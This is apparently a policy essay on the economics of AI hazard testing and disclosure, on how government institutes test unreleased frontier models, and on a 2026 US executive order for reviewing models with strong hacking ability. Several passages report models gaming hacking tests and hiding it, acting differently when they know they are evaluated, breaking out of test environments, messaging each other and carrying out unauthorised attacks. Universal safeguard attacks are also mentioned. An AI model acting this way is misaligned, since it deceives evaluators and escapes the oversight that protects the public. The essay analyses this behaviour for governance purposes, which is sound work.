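*Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, models investors who sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the information must be before the firm withholds it. A government could therefore discourage a company from hiding results by learning which tests it has run, even without seeing the results. For frontier models, the government would need to ask about each hazard separately, because every major developer tests its models for something,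 but not necessarily for the hazard in question. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had not checked whether its hacking tests had reached real organisations. Outsiders who concluded from its silence on the subject that it was hiding something it knew would have been mistaken, although they would have had good reason to worry.

### The choice to test

Dye's equation takes the share of informed companies as given, but companies choose whether to become informed. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied firms that can pay to learn how much harm their product will do. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm can test, publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm must publish a bad result too and will lose sales, so the information is worth less to it and fewer firms pay to test.

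Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, had already described the paradox that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When firms obey a disclosure law, buyers can infer that a silent firm has not tested, so they assume its product is average. Without the law, buyers suspect a silent firm of hiding a bad result, even if it has not tested.

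A simple formula shows how large the effect can be. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a model has a hazard with probability p = 0.10, and that a test finds the hazard, if there is one, with probability d = 0.8. If the company misses it, the company loses L = 200. Fixing it costs F = 100, having to disclose it costs a further R, and the test itself costs c = 5. The value of testing to the company is then:

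p·d·(L − F − R) − c

If the company can fix the problem quietly, R is 0 and the value of testing is 0.08 × 100 − 5 = +3, so it tests. If disclosure brings a penalty of 50, R is 50 and the value falls to 0.08 × 50 − 5 = −1, so it does not test. The company no longer gains from testing once R reaches 37.5.

Society has more at stake than the company. If the hazard would cost society as a whole 2,000, the test is worth 0.08 × (2,000 − 100) − 5 = +147. If the penalty is a fine, this sum leaves it out, because someone else gains what the company loses. A reporting law that adds 50 to R can therefore make the test slightly unprofitable for the company, and if the company then skips it, society loses a benefit of 147.

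Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off. Voluntary disclosure encourages companies to test more, so consumers get more good news about products. This argument is weaker for frontier models. A shopper benefits from learning that a mattress is safer than average, but Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer, and good news about other models would not have protected it. When a hazard threatens third parties, the case for letting a company stay silent depends on whether it fixes the problems it finds.

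The result changes under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell showed that mandatory and voluntary disclosure are then equivalent, because consumers are compensated for any harm and need not care about the risk. In the formula, strict liability would raise L to 2,000, and testing would be worth 143 to the company even with R at 50. Strict liability has these effects only if the company can pay and the victims can prove who harmed them. When Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, it did not know which model was responsible.

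### Comparing the remedies

The table uses the same invented numbers to compare ways of getting the company to test. Each row starts from R = 50 and makes one change.

| Remedy | Change | Value of testing to the company | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −1, so it does not test | 0 |
| Duty to test | The company must test | −1, but it tests | +147 |
| Safe harbour | R falls to 0 | +3 | +147 |
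| Government pays for the test | The company's c falls to 0 | +4 | +147 |
| Government expertise | d rises to 1 | 0 | +185 if the company tests |

In this example, a duty to test works as well as a safe harbour if the company runs a proper test, but a loosely written law lets it run a weak one. Suppose a weak test costs 1 and finds only one hazard in ten. The company would prefer it, because it would lose 0.5 instead of the 1 it loses on a proper test. Society's benefit would fall from 147 to 18.

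Regulators have long had trouble specifying tests. Polinsky and Shavell noted that US rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke. They wrote that a government with perfect control over testing should also require disclosure. With AI, the regulator knows even less about what a good test would be. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns that companies may have an incentive to make their evaluations too easy to pass, and suggests paying third parties to develop them. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) found that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to favour simple pass/fail certificates, and that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

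A safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish someone who reports in good faith, avoids this problem because the company now wants to find the hazard. But the law controls only part of R. The rest is embarrassment, lost customers and help to rivals. In this example, the promise must remove at least 12.5 of the 50 before the company will test. If the promise went too far and also forgave part of the harm done by a missed hazard, reducing L to 150, testing would again be worth −1.

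When the government pays, the company will accept the test as long as R is below 100. However, Plambeck and Taylor (2015) argue in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* that testing by a regulator can reduce firms' efforts to comply, because it crowds out the tests that firms sometimes run on each other's products in the hope of getting them banned. This matters less for unreleased models, which competitors cannot get hold of, than for models already on sale.

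Government expertise does little for the company's incentives in the table, since even a perfect test only lets the company break even. Expertise matters far more when the company is unlikely to find the hazard on its own. If Anthropic's own staff could have found a nuclear hazard only one time in ten, a test costing 5 would have had a net value to society of 14. Weapons specialists who raised the chance of detection, d, to 0.8 would have increased that net value to 147.

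Voluntary testing by a safety institute combines several of these remedies. The government supplies staff and secret knowledge, and the company learns of any flaws privately. If c and R are 0 and d is 1, testing is worth +10 to the company, which may help explain why developers submit their models when no law requires it.

Another possible remedy is to punish companies for hiding what they know, but tougher penalties do not automatically produce more disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who must pay damages if buyers catch him withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Dye found that higher damages, or a higher chance of getting caught, made the seller disclose less often. One explanation is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset the seller has said nothing about. The result should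 not carry over directly to fines for AI companies, because a fine paid to the state does not compensate the customer.

### What the formula leaves out

The cost of fixing a hazard depends on what competitors do. If a repair delays a release and a rival launches first, F might be 250 instead of 100. The company would then rather risk the loss of 200 than repair the model, and it would gain nothing from even a free, confidential test. Sharing results can also speed up a race. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that dangerous abilities tend to go along with general ability, so competitors may learn from a published result that they are falling behind and be tempted to cut back on safety to catch up.

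Companies also run many tests and can choose which to report. Milgrom considered a salesman with a fixed number of test results and a buyer with time to look at only a few. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This protects a buyer who knows how many results exist. A government that sees five good results should therefore ask how many tests the company ran. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers may disclose selectively in model cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and limits. It also warns of "safetywashing", in which an organisation publishes figures that make it look safe without making it safer.

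The economists' models treat a company as one person who either knows something or doesn't. Real companies have staff who may know more than their leaders, as at OpenAI in May 2026, and may speak up. The risk that an employee will reveal a bad result makes hiding it less attractive, but can also discourage testing. If a bad result has a 50% chance of leaking and a leak would cost the company 80, the expected cost is 40. That is above the break-even point of 37.5, so the company in the example would not test, even with no legal duty to disclose. Protection for staff who report hazards therefore works best when the company has to run the tests.

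The calculation also changes when the parties will meet again. Grossman assumed that buyer and seller never would, because this made the strongest case for hiding things. An AI company brings new models to the same government testers every few months, and they will remember if it misled them. One company's disclosure also affects what outsiders expect of the others. Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, describe how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, showed that bad news about a market can make firms that had been waiting release their information immediately.

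The summer of 2026 looks similar, since Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. But the banks already had their loan figures, while Anthropic had to look for problems. OpenAI's disclosure changed the value of testing as well as telling. It raised p in the formula, because a fault in one company's tests made a similar fault elsewhere more likely. It probably raised L too, because a company that ignored a public warning would look worse if outsiders later found a break-in.

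### Designing rules for companies that know more

Instead of choosing among remedies one at a time, a regulator could try to write rules that lead risky companies to stay away voluntarily. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people with private information produce the result the designer wants. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI providers whose models a regulator can test only from the outside.

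In this scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets the maximum price the provider may charge, depending on how its system performs in tests. The regulator designs the menu so that a provider with an acceptable system can expect to earn back the fee, while one with an unacceptable system cannot. This moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the provider, which knows more about the system.

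Singh and colleagues proved that such a menu exists only if the set of unacceptable test distributions is closed and convex. A set is closed if it includes its boundary, and this one is convex if any random mixture of two unacceptable systems is also unacceptable. Rules with several requirements usually fail the convexity condition. Suppose a regulator allows harmful answers to at most 6% of requests about biology and at most 6% of requests about hacking. Model A gives harmful answers to 10% of the biology requests and none of the hacking ones, and model B does the reverse. Both models fail, but a provider that sends each request to A or B with equal probability has a rate of 5% on both subjects and passes.

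The regulator could refuse every system that such a mixture could imitate, but it would also refuse an honest provider whose single model scores 5% on both. Or it could limit the combined rate to, say, 9%, which stops the trick but lets through a model with 8% on biology and 0% on hacking. Singh and colleagues describe both compromises. This is a warning for governments that test models separately for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

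The scheme also assumes that a provider knows how its own system behaves, which is harder to accept for frontier models. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), developers and others often discover unexpected abilities and tendencies only after a system is in use. A company that wrongly believes its model is safe will pay the fee. It may lose money on the licence, but the model will be on the market, because the scheme works through incentives and does not physically prevent a release.

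The practical versions also assume that test results are independent samples of how the system behaves in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats an evaluation as a game between the tester and a possibly misaligned AI, and says that in a well-designed test the AI cannot tell testing from deployment. Current models often can tell the difference. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), models that were told they were under evaluation distorted information less and took fewer risky paths, but also shifted slightly towards selective underperformance. A licence based on such results would reward good behaviour during tests, even if the model behaved worse in use.

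Another difficulty is that the test must be very accurate when a provider could earn far more than the fee. To keep bad systems out, the chance that one passes must be no higher than the fee divided by the most the provider could earn. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, on software that classifies pictures of birds, the fee was 15 and earnings were capped at 250, so the test could wrongly pass up to 6% of bad systems. If a frontier developer paid $10 million for a chance to earn $10 billion, the limit would be one in a thousand. Such accuracy is expensive when hazards are rare. Anthropic first found about one bad run in 23,500, and a tester would need about 70,000 clean runs to be 95% sure that a model's rate was below that.

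Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real providers may be less rational than their theory assumes, or may coordinate with each other, and that high entry costs could favour large incumbents. Their scheme also treats each provider's result as independent of what the others do, so it leaves out races between providers. The loophole they found depends on the regulator seeing only a service's answers. A safety institute with direct access to models A and B can test each one separately, so the provider gains nothing by mixing them.

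## How does a government institute test a company's unreleased model?

A government institute tests an unreleased model by agreement with the company that built it. The company gives the institute's staff access to the model, often including a version without safeguards. The staff run tests they prepared in advance, report their findings privately, and may test again after the company makes fixes. The institute may then publish some of the results. A quick round takes a week or two. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards, one of the best documented cases, went through repeated rounds from May to August 2025.

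### The agreement

Companies' terms of service normally forbid customers from attacking their models, so a tester needs permission first. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed a waiver of these terms among the things CAISI gets from its memoranda of understanding with developers. CAISI and the developers also exchange test results in confidence, which can help developers improve their safeguards and CAISI improve its methods.

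CAISI's first two memoranda, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said CAISI had renegotiated the older ones to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

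The companies may have felt some pressure to sign, since making voluntary reviews work could help them avoid compulsory ones. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering clearing new models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive traced the administration's change of mind to Anthropic's announcement that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws.

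Specialists from other agencies help CAISI test models through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce began in November 2024 with members from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. They jointly develop tests and run red-teaming exercises on subjects ranging from nuclear and biological weapons to critical infrastructure.

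NIST says one of the taskforce's goals is to pass findings to national security agencies for their own use. A company that lends a model to CAISI, a civilian body, can therefore expect military and intelligence officials to learn what the model can do.

The British institute has made its own agreements with several of the same companies. According to its list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, it signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day as NIST's announcement. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year, they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

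### Levels of access

What testers can find depends on how much of the model they can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access.

| Level | What the tester can do | What this can reveal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Dangerous abilities and weak filters that show up in the answers | Results depend on the tester's skill at prompting, and rare behaviour is easy to miss |
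| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, and train the model further on the tester's own data | More exact estimates of behaviour, and abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out | The tester may learn trade secrets or ways to beat the safeguards, which could leak |
| White-box | See and change all the model's internal signals, and control how further training works | Abilities and behaviour that questioning misses entirely | The greatest risk that someone reconstructs or steals the model |

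Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester with black-box access would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester with grey-box access may be able to see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and could read off the one-in-10,000 figure after asking once. Longer answers are harder to measure this way because a model can phrase the same dangerous advice in many ways.

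White-box access helps when a model has an ability it does not show in its answers. Testers can alter the signals inside the model and see whether the ability appears, or look for internal patterns associated with lying. The company does not have to hand over a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that testers could work on site or through an interface that keeps the model on the company's servers. In practice, companies often restrict outside testers to black-box access.

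Testers also benefit from documents about the training data, the safeguards and the company's own test results. How much of this a company shares can vary widely. At the low end, OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At the high end, a company would share its full test reports and transcripts so that outsiders could check whether it had tested properly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose basing access on how much the model has changed, with black-box access for a minor update and white-box access for a model far more capable than its predecessors.

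### Why testers want a model without safeguards

If a model with safeguards refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester can't tell whether the model knows the answer. Someone may later find a way round the refusal, and the government needs to know how much harm that could do. UK AISI therefore asked companies, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), for two versions of each model, the one they planned to release and a "helpful only" one that had not learned to refuse. It also asked to be able to switch other safeguards on and off and to train the models further.

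A helpful-only model can be useful for testing safeguards. Anthropic found that it let government testers measure more precisely how harmful an answer was. An attack that gets past a filter but produces an answer useless to a criminal is less serious than one that produces working instructions.

A tester can question a helpful-only model, which has its safeguards removed, without seeing anything inside it. Charnock and colleagues count this as black-box access. For their 2025 tests, the institutes got helpful-only models and some grey-box access, such as Anthropic's live filter scores.

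Testers learn little from an unprotected model about what an ordinary customer can get from the finished product, so they need to study both. Unprotected models are also dangerous to run, as UK AISI's incident in July 2026 showed. The institute has since changed how it secures its tests, and in October it described the changes and the work that remained.

### Planning and running the tests

UK AISI chooses models it expects to match or surpass the best existing ones. In 2024 it tested how much the models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, how they affected people and society, how well they could act on their own, and how strong their safeguards were. By 2026 it was also testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and attacking the systems AI companies use to monitor their models.

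Testers start by planning around a possible route from a model's ability to actual harm. If the concern is an inexperienced criminal, for example, they write their requests as such a person would. Before the institute gets the model, it writes down its methods, scoring rules and the general form of its results. It calls this preregistration, a term borrowed from science. Preregistration saves time when a release is close and makes it harder for testers to change the standard after seeing the results.

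Only staff who need to know about a test may see its details. The institute gives separate code names to each major AI company and each pre-release exercise, so that someone who sees a stray message cannot tell which company is about to release a model.

The institute tests models in three tiers, a system it said in 2024 it was working towards. The first tier consists of automated tests, such as question sets that another AI model marks using instructions written by experts. These take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend another one to two weeks on the second tier, developing better prompts and new attacks. The third tier can take several weeks. Experts attack the model at length, and the institute may compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as a search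 engine.

This saves effort, but a hazard that the automated tests miss will not trigger a closer examination. The institute acknowledged that it did not know to what extent the quick tests could substitute for the slow ones.

Staff also give the same tasks to people or earlier models so they can compare the scores. They use one set of tasks for elicitation and another for the final score, because otherwise they might tune the model to the test and overestimate its abilities.

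Cheating can also make scores too high. An AI agent may solve a hacking challenge by exploiting a mistake in the test instead of doing the task. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had checked for this behaviour had tried it. When asked, the models did not reliably report the cheating, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. A high score can therefore be misleading unless someone has checked how the model got it. NIST also lists CAISI research on cheating by AI agents.

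A test environment that holds an agent securely may still reveal who is running it. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an agent in a closed environment on its own research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. If models behave better when they know they are being watched, such clues could make a model look safer in tests than it is.

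### The joint tests of 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of tests by CAISI and UK AISI. The accounts describe in unusual detail what happens after the testers find a problem.

CAISI's best-known result concerned ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and software on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, but found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities after its release. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where they had logged in.

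At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the combination worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The CAISI team included specialists in both cybersecurity and AI, and a team with only one kind of expertise might have dismissed the flaws.

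UK AISI's work with OpenAI was slower and more continuous. It began in May 2025 and covered the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came out in July and August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI supplied helpful-only models, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would have kept interrupting the testers.

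The institute's findings led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its rules, and to others by training its filters further.

Anthropic's account covers the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Both institutes tested several versions of these filters before release and kept testing afterwards. Anthropic describes five kinds of finding, including disguised requests that the filters failed to recognise and an automated system that kept improving its own attacks. When Anthropic published the account, it had patched some of the weaknesses and was still using the latest result from the automated system to improve its defences.

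| What the institutes tested | Tester | What they found | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Two vulnerabilities | Within one business day |
| Biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | UK AISI | Enough for more than a dozen vulnerability reports | Not given for individual reports |
| Filters on Claude models | CAISI and UK AISI | Five kinds of finding, no total given | Not given |

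The one-day repair is impressive, but it is the only repair time that either company published. Neither company said how serious each weakness was or how many remained open. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* add little and refer readers to the companies' posts for details. Most of what the public knows about these tests therefore comes from the companies whose products had the flaws.

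The retests provide some evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger over the summer. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, meaning one method that works for many different harmful requests. Its attempts also set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

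The safeguards were still not unbreakable. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal attacks against the best-defended systems.

### What the public learns

The institute gives the company the details of each weakness but publishes only selected results. When the British institute was new, the trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and would not publish proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

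The institute also keeps some information from the companies. It does not want to reveal its full methods, and it has asked companies to guarantee that they will not record its requests to their models. A company that kept the test questions could train a model on them, even by accident, and the model would then score well without being any safer. In 2024 the institute was still working out how to tell a developer about findings related to national security.

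Within these limits, the British institute publishes a good deal. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was better at hacking than earlier models. The institute had tested it before deployment. It later received and tested a newer version, and published those results in May. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models had.

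In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order on AI security, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order set up a separate classified process for judging models' hacking ability. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again where possible. In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

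Some of CAISI's work still came out during the pause. In July UK AISI published a joint assessment by the two institutes of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In October the company Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks for government agencies through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which uses a new abbreviation for the centre. But in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

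### Objections and replies

Many testers have too little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Testers with only a few days can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. A week is barely enough for the first of UK AISI's three tiers.

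Longer testing windows can delay a release, and a company may change the model so much in 20 days that the tested version is no longer the one it sells. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, though it did not yet know how to judge whether a model is similar enough. OpenAI argues that continuing collaborations can achieve more than a single test before release. Its own experience supports this, since the institute attacked the safeguards for months and had time to test the repairs. But good preparation alone cannot make up for the lack of time when an institute gets a new and much more capable model a week before launch.

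Companies also choose what to hand over, and because the testing is voluntary, neither CAISI nor UK AISI can easily check that what it received is complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests companies run themselves or on evaluators they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because CAISI and UK AISI do not work for the companies.

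Companies have real security concerns, because an evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or a method for defeating a safeguard. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes research by a British defence think tank based on workshops with 39 experts. The research found no standard procedures for withdrawing access, so evaluators who no longer need it may keep it indefinitely. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already handle such problems with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. These measures should work well for documents but would do less to contain an unprotected model that can hack its way out of a test.

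UK AISI published an unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra, which is evidence that an institute can depend on companies' goodwill and still risk offending them. But outsiders cannot know what an institute has decided not to publish.

In the United States, political dependence is now at least as serious a concern. Chris Fall, the CAISI director who had welcomed the May agreements, resigned in July, three months after his selection, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and its staff reported to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence. In June, a House committee had advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If enacted, the bill would make it harder for an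 administration to abolish the centre, but not necessarily harder to direct its work.

Cooperating with an institute does not protect a company from the rest of the government. CIO Dive noted that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026, even though the company was taking part in CAISI's testing. Other developers may conclude that cooperation will benefit them less than they had hoped.

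Finally, neither institute can stop a release. If testers found a serious hazard the day before a launch, they could warn the company and their own government, but the company could still release the model. UK AISI argued in 2024 that the science was too young for a test to certify a model as safe. That is a good reason not to treat a passed test as permission to release, but a weaker reason to deny the institutes any power to delay a model that fails, because it is much easier to show that a model has a hazard than to show that it has none.

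## How does the US review of models with strong hacking ability work?

The United States reviews models with strong hacking ability through a voluntary process led by the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other selected organisations receive it. President Trump created the process on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. His administration finished the detailed rules by 1 August but has not published them.

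### What the order allows

Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a voluntary framework for developers and a classified way to measure how well AI models can hack. A model whose hacking ability meets a set threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), among others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

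Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model, on terms that protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. The developer can also help officials choose "trusted partners", which get the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing these partners.

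A developer may refuse all of this. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or any other compulsory permission for developing or releasing a model. The government can still use other powers, as it did with Anthropic ten days later. The order also gives developers no rights they can enforce in court, so a company that disagrees with the NSA director's decision cannot rely on the order to challenge it.

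The review covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreements.

### What the 30 days mean

In the order, the 30 days run up to the developer's planned release "to other trusted partners". The public release may come much later, and the order sets no date for it. Many news reports got this wrong. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) both described a review lasting up to a month before a model's public release.

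The table follows an imaginary model through the process. All the dates are invented.

| Date | What happens | What the order fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The company asks whether its unfinished model is a covered frontier model | The company may ask, but need not |
| 18 January | The NSA director decides that it is | No deadline for the decision |
| 1 February | The company gives the government access | The company may refuse |
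| 3 March | The company releases the model to trusted partners, including a bank and an electricity supplier | The government's access before this date lasts up to 30 days |
| 3 March to 14 April | The partners use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems | No minimum or maximum |
| 14 April | The company releases the model to the public | No date, and no permission needed |

The public gets this model 72 days after the government does. That is six weeks after 3 March, the date the model would come out if the 30 days ran up to the public release. Another company might release its model to partners and the public on the same day, or give the government only a week.

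Models have spent very different lengths of time with partners before public release. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to a small group of organisations in April 2026 and released a public version with more safeguards about two months later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after giving it to partners.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, because AI models can now find them faster than people can fix them. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with help from CISA, the Pentagon, infrastructure companies and open-source software suppliers. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was already operating when officials announced it.

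Someone who uses an AI model to find a flaw in widely used free software can report it through a platform that officials developed with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Under the order, the clearinghouse must then confirm the flaw, decide how urgent it is and coordinate the repair. It also coordinates who scans which software, so that companies do not all spend time finding the same flaw. Officials also plan to look for flaws themselves using closed models, including Mythos.

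A faster system could help a great deal. After hackers exploited Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool, in 2021, government and industry took months to find and fix the affected software, according to CyberScoop.

But Gold Eagle deals with flaws in software, and the order gives it no role in collecting information about how AI models behave. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, the software flaw they used would have been suitable to report, but not their habit of leaving each other messages.

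Companies also have reasons to hesitate about sending reports. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* notes that the clearinghouse will succeed only if industry trusts it enough to share findings. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a litigant might later subpoena what a company has shared. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect participants from liability and antitrust claims, but only for information within its scope. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to hack. Ropes & Gray therefore advises companies that run such agents to check their legal exposure.

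### How Trump came to sign it

The order grew out of alarm over Mythos. After Anthropic announced the model in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks. The National Cyber Director's office met technology companies and trade groups at the end of the month, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). At the time, officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. Just Security reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further and suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug".

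Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but called off the event hours beforehand. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) quotes him as saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He also told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

According to Semafor, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, had persuaded the White House to shelve the order, while OpenAI supported it. In Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), one person called the order unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted", referring to people who fear an AI catastrophe. Semafor reports that even this version would not have created a formal licensing regime.

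Trump signed the new version 12 days later without a ceremony. The main publicly known change is how long the government gets access. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, compares the signed order with a leaked text of the earlier version and finds them almost identical, except that the access period was shortened from 90 days to 30. Gizmodo also mentions a 90-day window in an earlier draft. If the leaked text is genuine, the opponents won a shorter review but did not stop the NSA from getting its new role.

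### Reviews before the rules were ready

The government intervened in releases before the framework was in place. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary, because it apparently followed a report from Amazon of a way to bypass the safeguards and was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold.

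OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two weeks later, on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners. It had planned a public launch but said the government had asked it to change the plan. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the public launch followed the next day. These details come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

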